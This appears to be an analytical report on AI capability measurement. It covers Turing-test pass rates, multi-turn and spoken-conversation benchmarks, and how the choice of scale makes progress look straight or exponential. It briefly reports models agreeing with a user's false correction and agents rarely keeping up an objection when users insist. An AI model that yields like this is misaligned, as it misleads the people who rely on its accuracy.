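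Judges tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal, direct manner as signs of a human. A persona prompt can make a chatbot show more of these signs than an ordinary participant. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says of the test, "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness".

In a two-party test, a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. Judges sometimes mistake people for machines, so a machine's score should be compared with how often judges recognise real people, rather than with the 50% mark. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) found that, after five-minute chats, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%, but recognised actual people significantly more often than GPT-4. In an earlier study, the best version of GPT-4 reached 49.7%,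 against 66% for people.

A pass rate has even less room for exponential growth than an ordinary percentage score. Starting from ELIZA's 23%, it can double only once before reaching the level of a perfect imitation. After that, better conversation need not raise it, and a further rise would indicate a new difference from people. GPT-5 came out about a year after Llama 3.1 and is much stronger on other tests, but it scored only three points higher in the 15-minute games. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 faced different judges for different lengths of time, so the drop from 73% to 59% does not show a decline.

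There is also no reliable trend below 50%. Without a persona, scores rose within a year from 21% for GPT-4o to 36% for GPT-4.5, but two systems are not enough to determine the shape of a curve. GPT-4.5's 73% was with a persona, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 21%.

### Does the result depend on the persona and on short chats?

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by 18, so Jones and Bergen's test measured the systems together with instructions researchers had written. Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

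A newer model seems to have managed both. For a test in Finnish, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. Beyond that prompt, they told it only to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that the judges would beat chance, partly because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language.

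In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times in their final verdicts. They did worst when they relied on linguistic clues, which led to wrong verdicts more often than right ones. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested known weaknesses of language models.

This result is uncertain because it comes from only 36 games. Over many more games, judges might identify the human about two-thirds of the time. But the experiment weakens the objection that a language model needs a persona written by a researcher to pass.

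The study provides less evidence about long conversations than the length of its games suggests. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but every participant was a judge and a respondent at the same time, and half asked no more than five questions. Jones and Bergen's chats could also be very short. *HAL* (2026) analysed the published transcripts and discarded every game in which either conversation had fewer than 50 words, because such short exchanges are either obvious or uninformative.

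The 15-minute replication is the best answer to this objection so far, since tripling the time did not help judges recognise Llama. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) also found no significant effect of length. Its participants compared human group discussions with AI-generated ones and picked the human discussion 61% of the time, so they noticed some differences. Neither study covers conversations that continue over days, where a system would have to keep its invented life story consistent.

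Differences can also remain when people fail to spot them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78% of the time. Text conversation therefore still contains clues that a careful reader could use, which leaves some room to imitate people more closely. Removing those clues would not necessarily make a chatbot more useful or pleasant to talk to.

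### Speech is easier to recognise

Spoken conversation leaves much more room for improvement. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Volunteers recorded short dialogues with them in a studio, and 397 people then listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was human. The results are based on 2,968 of these judgements, collected by mid-September 2025.

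Listeners took the AI systems for humans 7 to 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The researchers had made the test easier for the machines by equalising pauses and removing many human dialogues that contained interruptions, which most of the systems could not imitate.

Listeners with the most experience of AI classified 78.8% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64.2% for those with the least. If the public becomes more familiar with AI voices, an unchanged system could score lower in a later test. Pass rates could therefore rise more slowly than the systems improve.

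Li and colleagues also had people rate the dialogues on 18 qualities, such as rhythm, emotional expression and memory. The AI systems sounded too regular, put stress on the wrong words and seldom hesitated or took an audible breath. Their logic and memory scored close to human levels, but most of the dialogues lasted 20 to 60 seconds, so the systems had little to remember.

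## How fast are models improving at long and spoken conversations?

A chatbot that passes for human in a short exchange can still forget what the user told it ten messages earlier. Arena votes and five-minute Turing tests reveal little about this, so researchers have built separate tests for longer conversations. Most report the percentage of conversations a model handles properly, and tests of spoken conversation also measure delays in seconds.

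### How the tests work

A conversation test needs someone or something to play the user. In a scripted test, every model receives the same written conversation and adds only the next reply. This makes the comparison fair, but the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. In a simulated test, another language model plays the user and reacts to each reply. This is closer to a real conversation, but each model gets a slightly different one, and the simulated user also makes mistakes.

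Software can grade a reply that contains a number or changes a database. To grade more open-ended replies, test designers usually use a language model, often with a rubric of what a good reply must contain.

MT-Bench, from 2023, was the first widely used test of multi-turn conversation. Each item consisted of a question and one follow-up, and a judge model graded the answers out of ten. The test soon saturated. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all achieved near-perfect scores. This may be partly because a model can often treat a follow-up as a separate task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests overestimate how well models cope when information arrives bit by bit.

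### Remembering, revising and staying consistent

MultiChallenge is a scripted test of 273 conversations, with an average of five turns and about 1,200 words. It covers four skills:

| Skill | Conversations | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inference memory | 113 | use a detail the user mentioned earlier, without a reminder |
| Instruction retention | 69 | keep following a rule from the first message |
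| Self-coherence | 50 | stand by a correct earlier statement when the user contradicts it |
| Version editing | 41 | return to an earlier draft and change it as requested |

In one self-coherence conversation, the model explains that the user must register an e-reader after connecting it to Wi-Fi. The user later says that the device is connected and that the only step left is to choose a book. Most of the leading models agreed, even though their own earlier instructions included registering the device.

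For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contain nuts. A judge model then answered that question without seeing the rest of the conversation. Its verdicts matched those of experienced human raters about 93% of the time. When the judge model had to read the whole conversation and decide for itself, its verdicts matched only about 36% of the time, presumably because it missed the same details as the models it was judging.

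In January 2025, human raters gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the best score, 41.4%, followed by o1-preview with 37.2%. GPT-4o scored 12.5%. These scores were low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed, and then scored those same six models. A new model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would have scored higher, so the rise from these first scores exaggerates progress.

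In February 2026, Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, also changed the test by replacing the judge model and revising 54 of the conversations. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the new judge agrees with people over five percentage points more often. Scores from before and after these changes are not directly comparable.

An April 2026 copy of the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page includes models released over more than a year. The table shows the best score at the end of each month in which a new release raised it:

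| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 58.6% |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 65.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 71.4% |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 75.5% |

The top score rose by 24 points in just under 14 months, and the share of failed conversations halved from 48% to 24%. In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether a score of about 66 was a "soft ceiling" for current methods. Three models on the April leaderboard scored higher.

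These eight scores are the best series available for long conversations, but they don't show whether the growth is exponential. A straight line, an exponential and a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% all fit them about equally well, with a typical error of 1.6 or 1.7 points. If the curves continued to April 2027, the sigmoid would reach about 87%, the straight line about 93%, and the exponential more than 100%. Until then, the differences between the curves would be hard to distinguish from noise, because with only 273 conversations, the choice of conversations alone creates an uncertainty of about five points either way. Gupta and Siegel say they re-ran the latest frontier models after the revision, so some of the older scores may come from the previous judge.

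Scores also differ widely between skills. Gemini 3 Pro reached 82% on inference memory, but the best score on version editing in March 2026 was 57.5%, and the average was about 38.5%. Progress varied among developers too. Claude's best score rose by only about seven points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.2 points more than GPT-5.

Claude Opus 4.6, which led METR's software measurements in February 2026, scored 56% on this test without extended reasoning and 37% with the maximum amount of reasoning. The 37% is so low that it may reflect a technical problem with the run. But even 56% is below the score of o3, whose time horizon on software tasks is a sixth as long.

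### When the user explains the task in pieces

People often start with a vague request and add the details later. Laban and colleagues tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces they call shards. In one instruction, a school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to have 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the hourly rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

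A model that responds before it receives the detail about the melting will give an answer of three hours. The correct answer is five, so the model has to replace its first solution when that detail arrives.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per message. Each conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries of long documents. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in each setting, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

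Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages. On average, scores fell by 39% from the same model's score on the complete instruction. Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces was not the problem.

The models mainly became less reliable, rather than less able to solve the tasks. In the best tenth of runs, scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess missing details, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it. According to the paper, they did not recover after a wrong turn.

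Stronger models were not much better at avoiding this drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5% of its single-message score, o3 kept 64.1% and the small Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5%. The comparison somewhat favors weak models, because their scores start lower and have less room to fall. Extra reasoning did not help either. The two reasoning models wrote replies a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

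Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a page of automatically collected results, lists a later run from February 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode scored 94.7% on complete instructions and 60.8% on sharded ones, a relative drop of 36%. The run probably used the four tasks that have a right or wrong answer, since GPT-4o-mini's score of 86.9% on complete instructions nearly matches its 2025 average on them. DeepSeek's newer model did not improve on GPT-4.1, which averaged 63% on sharded instructions for those four tasks in 2025.

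Two sets of results are too little data to identify a trend. They are less than a year apart, and GPT-4o-mini's sharded score rose from 50.4% to 53.6% between them with no reported change to the model. The results do show that a model can score well above 90% on complete instructions and still fail more than a third of the same tasks in conversation.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause. They argue that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models understand, not from a lack of capability. Their method for closing this gap substantially reduced the drop across several models. Laban and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, having the user repeat all the details in a final message. This raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59% to 77%, still well short of its 93% on complete instructions.

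A chatbot can give the same wrong answer because it misunderstood the user or because it lacks the ability to answer correctly. The cause matters for the growth rate. If changing how the chatbot handles the conversation can remove much of the problem, scores might jump when developers adopt that change instead of rising steadily with each new model.

Laban and colleagues think they probably underestimated the problem, because real users change the subject, make mistakes or leave out something essential, whereas these simulated conversations always supplied enough information by the end. The set-up may still look artificially hard in one respect, since real users rarely reveal exactly one fact per message.

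### Completing a customer's request

In customer service, the model must also act on what it learns. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The model has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and use software tools to change a booking or an order. Afterwards, a program compares the company's database with the state it should be in. The program also checks whether the model gave the customer any required information, such as the price (*Counsel*, 2026). The shop part has 115 tasks.

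In June 2024, even leading models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure of reliability called pass^k, the probability that a model completes the same task in all of k attempts. In the shop, pass^8 was below 25%. This standard is demanding, since even a model with a 90% chance of completing each task would have a pass^8 of only 43% if its attempts were independent.

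The test has changed since 2024, so later results do not simply extend that year's series. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the test's successor, τ²-bench, which adds technical support for telephone customers. In these tasks the customer also has tools, so the model may have to talk someone through changing a setting on their phone. *J-tau* (October 2026), a Japanese version, reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after revisions, and that its method of combining scores overestimates some models. *T1-Bench* (2026) covers more kinds of service, again with a simulated customer, but its scores start a new series. To plot a growth curve, researchers would need to test old and new models on the same tasks with the same simulated customer.

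### How many turns before a conversation fails?

Unlike these percentages, the number of turns before the first failure has no ceiling. Suppose that each turn succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The probability that n turns in a row succeed is then pⁿ. The conversation has a 50% chance of getting that far without a failure when pⁿ = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

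For different success rates, the results are:

| Success rate per turn | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns at 50% | 7 | 14 | 34 | 69 | 138 | 693 |

Raising the success rate per turn from 95% to 99% lets a conversation run five times as long before a failure, because failures fall from one turn in 20 to one in 100. If developers halved the failure rate every year, the number of turns before a failure would double every year, even in a year when the success rate rose only from 99% to 99.5%.

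The calculation assumes that turns are independent, but Laban and colleagues' results contradict this. If a model completed 60% of two-turn conversations, independence would imply a success rate of 77% per turn and only 13% for an eight-turn conversation. In an additional experiment, the researchers split the same 31 instructions into two to eight shards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much worse with two shards than with the whole instruction, but splitting it further made little difference. Most of the decline seems to come from models answering before they have all the information, not from a fixed risk at each turn.

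Early mistakes of this kind make the 50% point come sooner. Suppose 40% of conversations go wrong at the first turn and never recover, and the rest have a 1% risk of failing at each later turn. The 50% point then comes after 19 turns instead of 69. Reducing the early failures from 40% to 20% moves it to 48 turns, even though the risk at each later turn is unchanged. If more than half of all conversations go wrong at the first turn, the model falls below 50% immediately, however reliable it is afterwards.

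A chart of turns survived could therefore stay flat for years and then rise sharply once early failures drop below 50%, without having a constant doubling time. The independent formula may be a better fit for a chat that moves between unrelated questions, because a wrong answer to one need not affect the next. It fits a long attempt to plan a journey or write a report much less well.

MultiChallenge scores did not fall noticeably as the number of turns increased, but the test grades only one reply to a prepared conversation of at most ten turns, so a model's mistakes cannot accumulate. None of these tests reports how many turns successive models complete before their first failure, so there is no data series to fit an exponential to.

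### Taking corrections

A model that makes a mistake can still recover if it responds well to a correction. Arena measures this in its Agent Mode, where people use models for tasks such as programming and research. These sessions can be far longer than the ones in MultiChallenge. In a sample from around the leaderboard's launch in June 2026, about 32% ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input, which can include files and tool output as well as the conversation.

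The original "steerability" score was the share of corrections that the model carried out to the user's satisfaction. Suppose that in 100 turns one model needs ten corrections and carries out nine, while another needs two and carries out one. The first model would score 90% and the second 50%, even though the second made far fewer mistakes and each left one unresolved.

On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score for this reason. It now counts every reply that can be judged, so a model gets credit for being right the first time. Repeated corrections of the same mistake also lower the score more than a single correction that works.

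Arena's figures do not yet form a usable history. In an August snapshot, Arena (2026) expressed its overall results as an improvement over the average model, with Claude Opus 5 at +12.19%. On this scale, every model could improve by the same amount without any score changing. Arena updated its method again on 18 November, and by 22 November Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) used a different scale, with steerability as one of four components. Arena has promised to recalculate earlier steerability scores with the September method. But the leaderboard is less than six months old, and even a consistent series of that length would be too short to distinguish a straight line from an exponential.

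A model can score high on steerability and still give in to users too easily, which is also a weakness. Arena found that agents sometimes object but rarely keep objecting when the user insists. This resembles the e-reader conversation in MultiChallenge, where the better reply was to disagree.

### Listening and speaking at the same time

With many voice assistants, only one side can speak at a time, as on a walkie-talkie. A full-duplex system keeps listening while it talks, so it has to tell a real interruption from a backchannel, such as an "mm-hm" that only shows attention.

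Full-Duplex-Bench, introduced in 2025, tests turn-taking with short audio clips. *DiffuPlex* (2026) gives the composition of version 1.0, which has 727 clips:

| Situation | Clips | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses mid-sentence | 353 | wait |
| The user interrupts | 200 | respond to the interruption |
| The user finishes speaking | 119 | reply promptly |
| Backchannels such as "mm-hm" | 55 | avoid taking over the conversation |

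Software records how often the system takes its turn and how long it takes to do so. A judge model also rates how relevant the reply is after an interruption, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026).

*D2* (2026), a paper from October 2026 that presents a new full-duplex system, reports these results for it and for an alternative called BayLing-Duplex:

| Measure | Qwen3-Omni-D2 | BayLing-Duplex |
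|---|---|---|
| Replies when the user has finished | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Average delay before that reply | 0.52 s | 5.57 s |
| Responds when the user interrupts | 99.5% | 100% |
| Average delay after an interruption | 0.40 s | 5.19 s |
| Quality of the reply after an interruption (1–5) | 4.56 | 3.55 |
| Waits during a pause (synthetic speech) | 21.3% | 72.2% |

Qwen3-Omni-D2 replies about ten times as fast, but it also interrupts during almost four out of five pauses. A system that spoke at every silence would have a perfect score for replying and a very short delay, but users couldn't pause without being interrupted. Shorter delays are evidence of better conversation only if the system also keeps waiting when it should.

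Changing the decision rule can shorten delays even when the model stays the same. *HiThink Turn* (2026) tested a module that decides when a voice system should speak. At first, the system acted only when the module predicted that a response was due. Letting the system also act on predicted interruptions raised its success rate on interruptions from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time from 3.38 to 1.32 seconds. A chart would show speed more than doubling, although the module's predictions had not changed.

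*TurnBench* (August 2026) compared 14 systems and shows that timing is still difficult. The strongest, VAP, recognised 84.5% of the points where a speaker had finished, with a median delay of 0.37 seconds. It recognised 94.5% of interruptions but took about a second. Earlier tests used their own definitions of interruptions and backchannels, which the paper criticises, so it is risky to join their results into one series.

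Full-Duplex-Bench itself has changed quickly. Version 1.5 added background voices and moments when the user talks to someone else. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) moved from separate clips to multi-turn conversations with an automated examiner. According to *EchoChain* (2026), that examiner adapts to the system it is testing, so two systems may face different interruptions.

EchoChain tests whether a system takes an interruption into account in its reasoning, which the earlier versions largely missed. For example, a voice assistant might stop talking when the user interrupts to say that the budget has halved, then keep recommending the same hotel. Scale Labs' *AudioMultiChallenge* tests the four MultiChallenge skills on recordings of real people, with hesitations, background noise and mid-sentence corrections. Both tests are closer to real conversation, but neither yet has a long series of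 results.

Delays are the most promising measure for a growth curve, but the results from autumn 2026 come from different kinds of system, and no source tracks the leading voice assistants over several years on the same version of a test. Delays also have little room left to fall, since halving Qwen3-Omni-D2's delay of 0.52 seconds just once would bring it close to the 0.2 seconds or so that people typically leave between turns.

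## Why does the same progress look straight on one chart and exponential on another?

Tests of long conversations cover little more than a year of progress, so people who want a longer trend usually turn to general measures of AI. The two best-known charts look very different. METR's time horizons curve steeply upward, from a few minutes in 2023 to 12 hours or more in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI computes for each model from many tests, has risen in an almost straight line since late 2024. The charts cover largely the same models and differ mostly because their vertical axes use different units.

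### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Any single test suits only a limited range of models. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both come close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 tests together on one scale, using the formula

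expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is the test's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If we treat the score as a probability of success, the odds are

odds = e^(α(C − D))

so every extra point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor. This is the arithmetic of Arena ratings, with a test in place of the opponent, except that each test has its own slope.

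Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two tests of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points for the same gain.

A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that come closest to matching all the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models, covering only a fifth of the possible combinations of model and test. The fit can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. The current index uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and gives a range of plausible values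 for each model. The fit does not use release dates, so the method doesn't force the scores to rise steadily.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. In the 2025 paper, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These are some of the models that set a record when they came out, or did so among models without step-by-step reasoning:

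| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
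| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fits separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Scores for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, while scores for non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. The reasoning line also started almost 5 points higher. The division is rough, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a reasoning model. The non-reasoning line therefore ends with GPT-4.5, and the two rates describe mostly different years.

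The data run to 1 September 2026. No model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then, which left the frontier nearly three points below the trend line, or about ten weeks behind. Newer flagships include Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If the trend has held, a record-setting model from November should have an ECI of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174.

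### The same models on two axes

Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. The scores turned out to be close to a straight-line function of the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of 0.85. On the paper's original scale, and with the horizon in minutes, the relation is

time horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured on its original tasks |
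|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

Adding a fixed amount to the capability score multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. The frontier score rose by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, which corresponds to horizons growing 7.6 times as long each year, or doubling about every four months. So the same progress can look straight on a chart of capability scores and exponential on a chart of horizons.

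METR's own results show this even without the ECI. When we plot the share of tasks each model solved instead of its horizon, the steep curve becomes roughly two straight lines, with the steeper one starting in 2024. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

That figure follows from the way METR's tasks are spread out. They range from one second to 30 hours of human work, which is nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread perfectly evenly over those doublings, each one would contain about 6% of the tasks. Suppose also that a model solves every task shorter than its horizon and none of the longer ones:

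| Time horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 71% | 77% | 83% | 89% | 95% |

At each step, the top row doubles and the bottom row rises by 6 points. The real suite follows this pattern less evenly, but closely enough that the two charts contain nearly the same information.

METR's finding that better models complete much longer tasks is a real discovery, not just a product of arithmetic. METR timed people separately from the models, and the models could have failed on short and long tasks alike. But the finding does not settle whether the minutes people take or the logarithm of those minutes better represents ability.

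### Does twice the horizon mean twice the ability?

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes. Opus 4.6 came out a little over two months later and had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability, the 426 minutes between them would be a greater advance than everything that led up to Opus 4.5, from the first computers through GPT-4 to the first reasoning models. On other axes the same step looks much smaller:

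| Axis | GPT-4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Last step as a share of the rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 3.5 | 293 | 719 | 147% |
| Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 | 0 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 20% |
| ECI | 126.2 | 150.0 | 155.0 | 21% |

The doublings and the ECI agree almost exactly. By both measures, Opus 4.6 was a large improvement for two months' work, equal to about a fifth of the progress of the previous 32 months.

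METR's value for Opus 4.6 is uncertain, with a wide interval, but the objection does not depend on that one model. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last step adds 8, more than the whole rise from 1 to 8. Anyone who equates ability with a quantity that doubles has to accept that each doubling adds as much ability as all previous progress combined.

Human working time may also exaggerate differences in ability. An experienced plumber might find a leak in ten minutes where a beginner needs two hours. The plumber is 12 times as fast, but "12 times as good a plumber" would be an odd description. Psychologists who study how long people take over test questions often use a model in which time grows exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and the person's ability:

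time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

METR saw differences of this size among professionals. The engineers who maintained METR's own software did tasks from it about ten times as fast as the people METR had hired to provide the human times, so the length of a task depends on who does it. If human time does grow with difficulty in this way, a model whose ability rises by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon, more because of how difficulty affects people's times than because of how AI improves.

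There is a good case for keeping hours as the unit, though. Employers pay for work by the hour, so a system that can take over an eight-hour assignment may be worth far more to them than one limited to an hour, even if the difference in intelligence is small. On this view, METR's chart shows exponential growth in potential economic value. The actual value has been harder to find. As horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, results from METR's studies of working programmers ranged from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

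The ECI's straight line is no more neutral. Its formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 73% as equal steps in capability, and does so for every test. That is an assumption about tests, and a different one would space the models differently. We can even turn the line into an exponential without changing a single prediction. If we define a model's strength as S = e^C and a test's strength as T = e^D, the ECI formula becomes

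expected score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

Whenever C rises in a straight line, S grows exponentially. Both versions predict the same scores, so no test result can be evidence for one over the other.

The doubling time is a free choice too. If we define strength as 2^(C/14) and adjust the exponent to match, it doubles every year on the current trend. With 2^(C/7), it doubles every six months. On Arena, the odds of winning a vote settle which version to use. The ECI has no such anchor, because the odds grow at a different rate on each test. Following Epoch AI's trend line through the two tests from earlier gives these expected results:

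| | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI on the trend line | 137.3 | 151.5 | 165.6 | +14 |
| ARC-AGI score | 15% | 78% | 99% | +63 points, then +20 |
| ARC-AGI odds | 0.18 | 3.6 | 70 | about ×20 |
| WeirdML score | 34% | 62% | 83% | +28 points, then +21 |
| WeirdML odds | 0.52 | 1.6 | 5.0 | about ×3 |

The same trend is steady when measured in ECI points, slowing in percentages and exponential in odds. The odds double about every three months on one test and every seven on the other.

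### Sudden jumps from all-or-nothing scoring

A similar argument began in 2022, when several researchers reported "emergent" abilities in language models, meaning tasks on which small models scored close to zero and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way the tasks were scored had produced many of these jumps.

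Suppose an arithmetic problem has a five-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, then its chance of a correct answer is that probability to the fifth power:

| Accuracy per digit | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

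The top row rises evenly, but the bottom row gains 5 points in the first step and 26 in the last. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic problems, the sudden jumps in scores became gradual improvement.

Critics answered that for many purposes only a fully correct answer counts, since a bank transfer with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues also found that on some tests, models stayed at the level of guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring probably explains some of the jumps, but not all of them.

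Most tests of long conversations also use all-or-nothing scoring. On τ-bench, for example, an agent fails the whole task if it changes the flight correctly but books the wrong suitcase. A rapid rise in scores on such a test could come from steady improvement at each step.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Changing the axis can change the shape of a whole curve, but it does not explain why a trend that was straight on one axis suddenly steepens on that axis. The ECI trend seems to have steepened this way in 2024. Ho and colleagues found a break in April of that year, when the frontier's pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons that October.

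The method behind the 2025 result produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a stricter test. It fits eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML. The curves include a single straight line, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, an exponential and a hyperbola.

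A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured its error on later ones, then added one more model to the early group and repeated the process to the end of the data. The main criterion was the average error over the following six months.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line in this test means exponential growth in hours, and the acceleration it found there means that the doubling time got shorter.

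WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

#### A possible effect of the tests themselves

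The tests changed at about the same time as the models. Many new tests appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. On average, scores on these tests rise about 1.5 times as steeply with model ability as scores on earlier tests, so the same improvement produces a larger gain in score.

The ECI is supposed to correct for this by estimating each test's slope. But this works fully only if all tests follow the same logistic shape, which is doubtful when they range from everyday reasoning to research mathematics. If they don't, some of the extra sharpness may show up as faster progress. The new tests could also shift the meaning of "general capability" toward mathematics and code, and the scores of models strong in those subjects would then rise faster.

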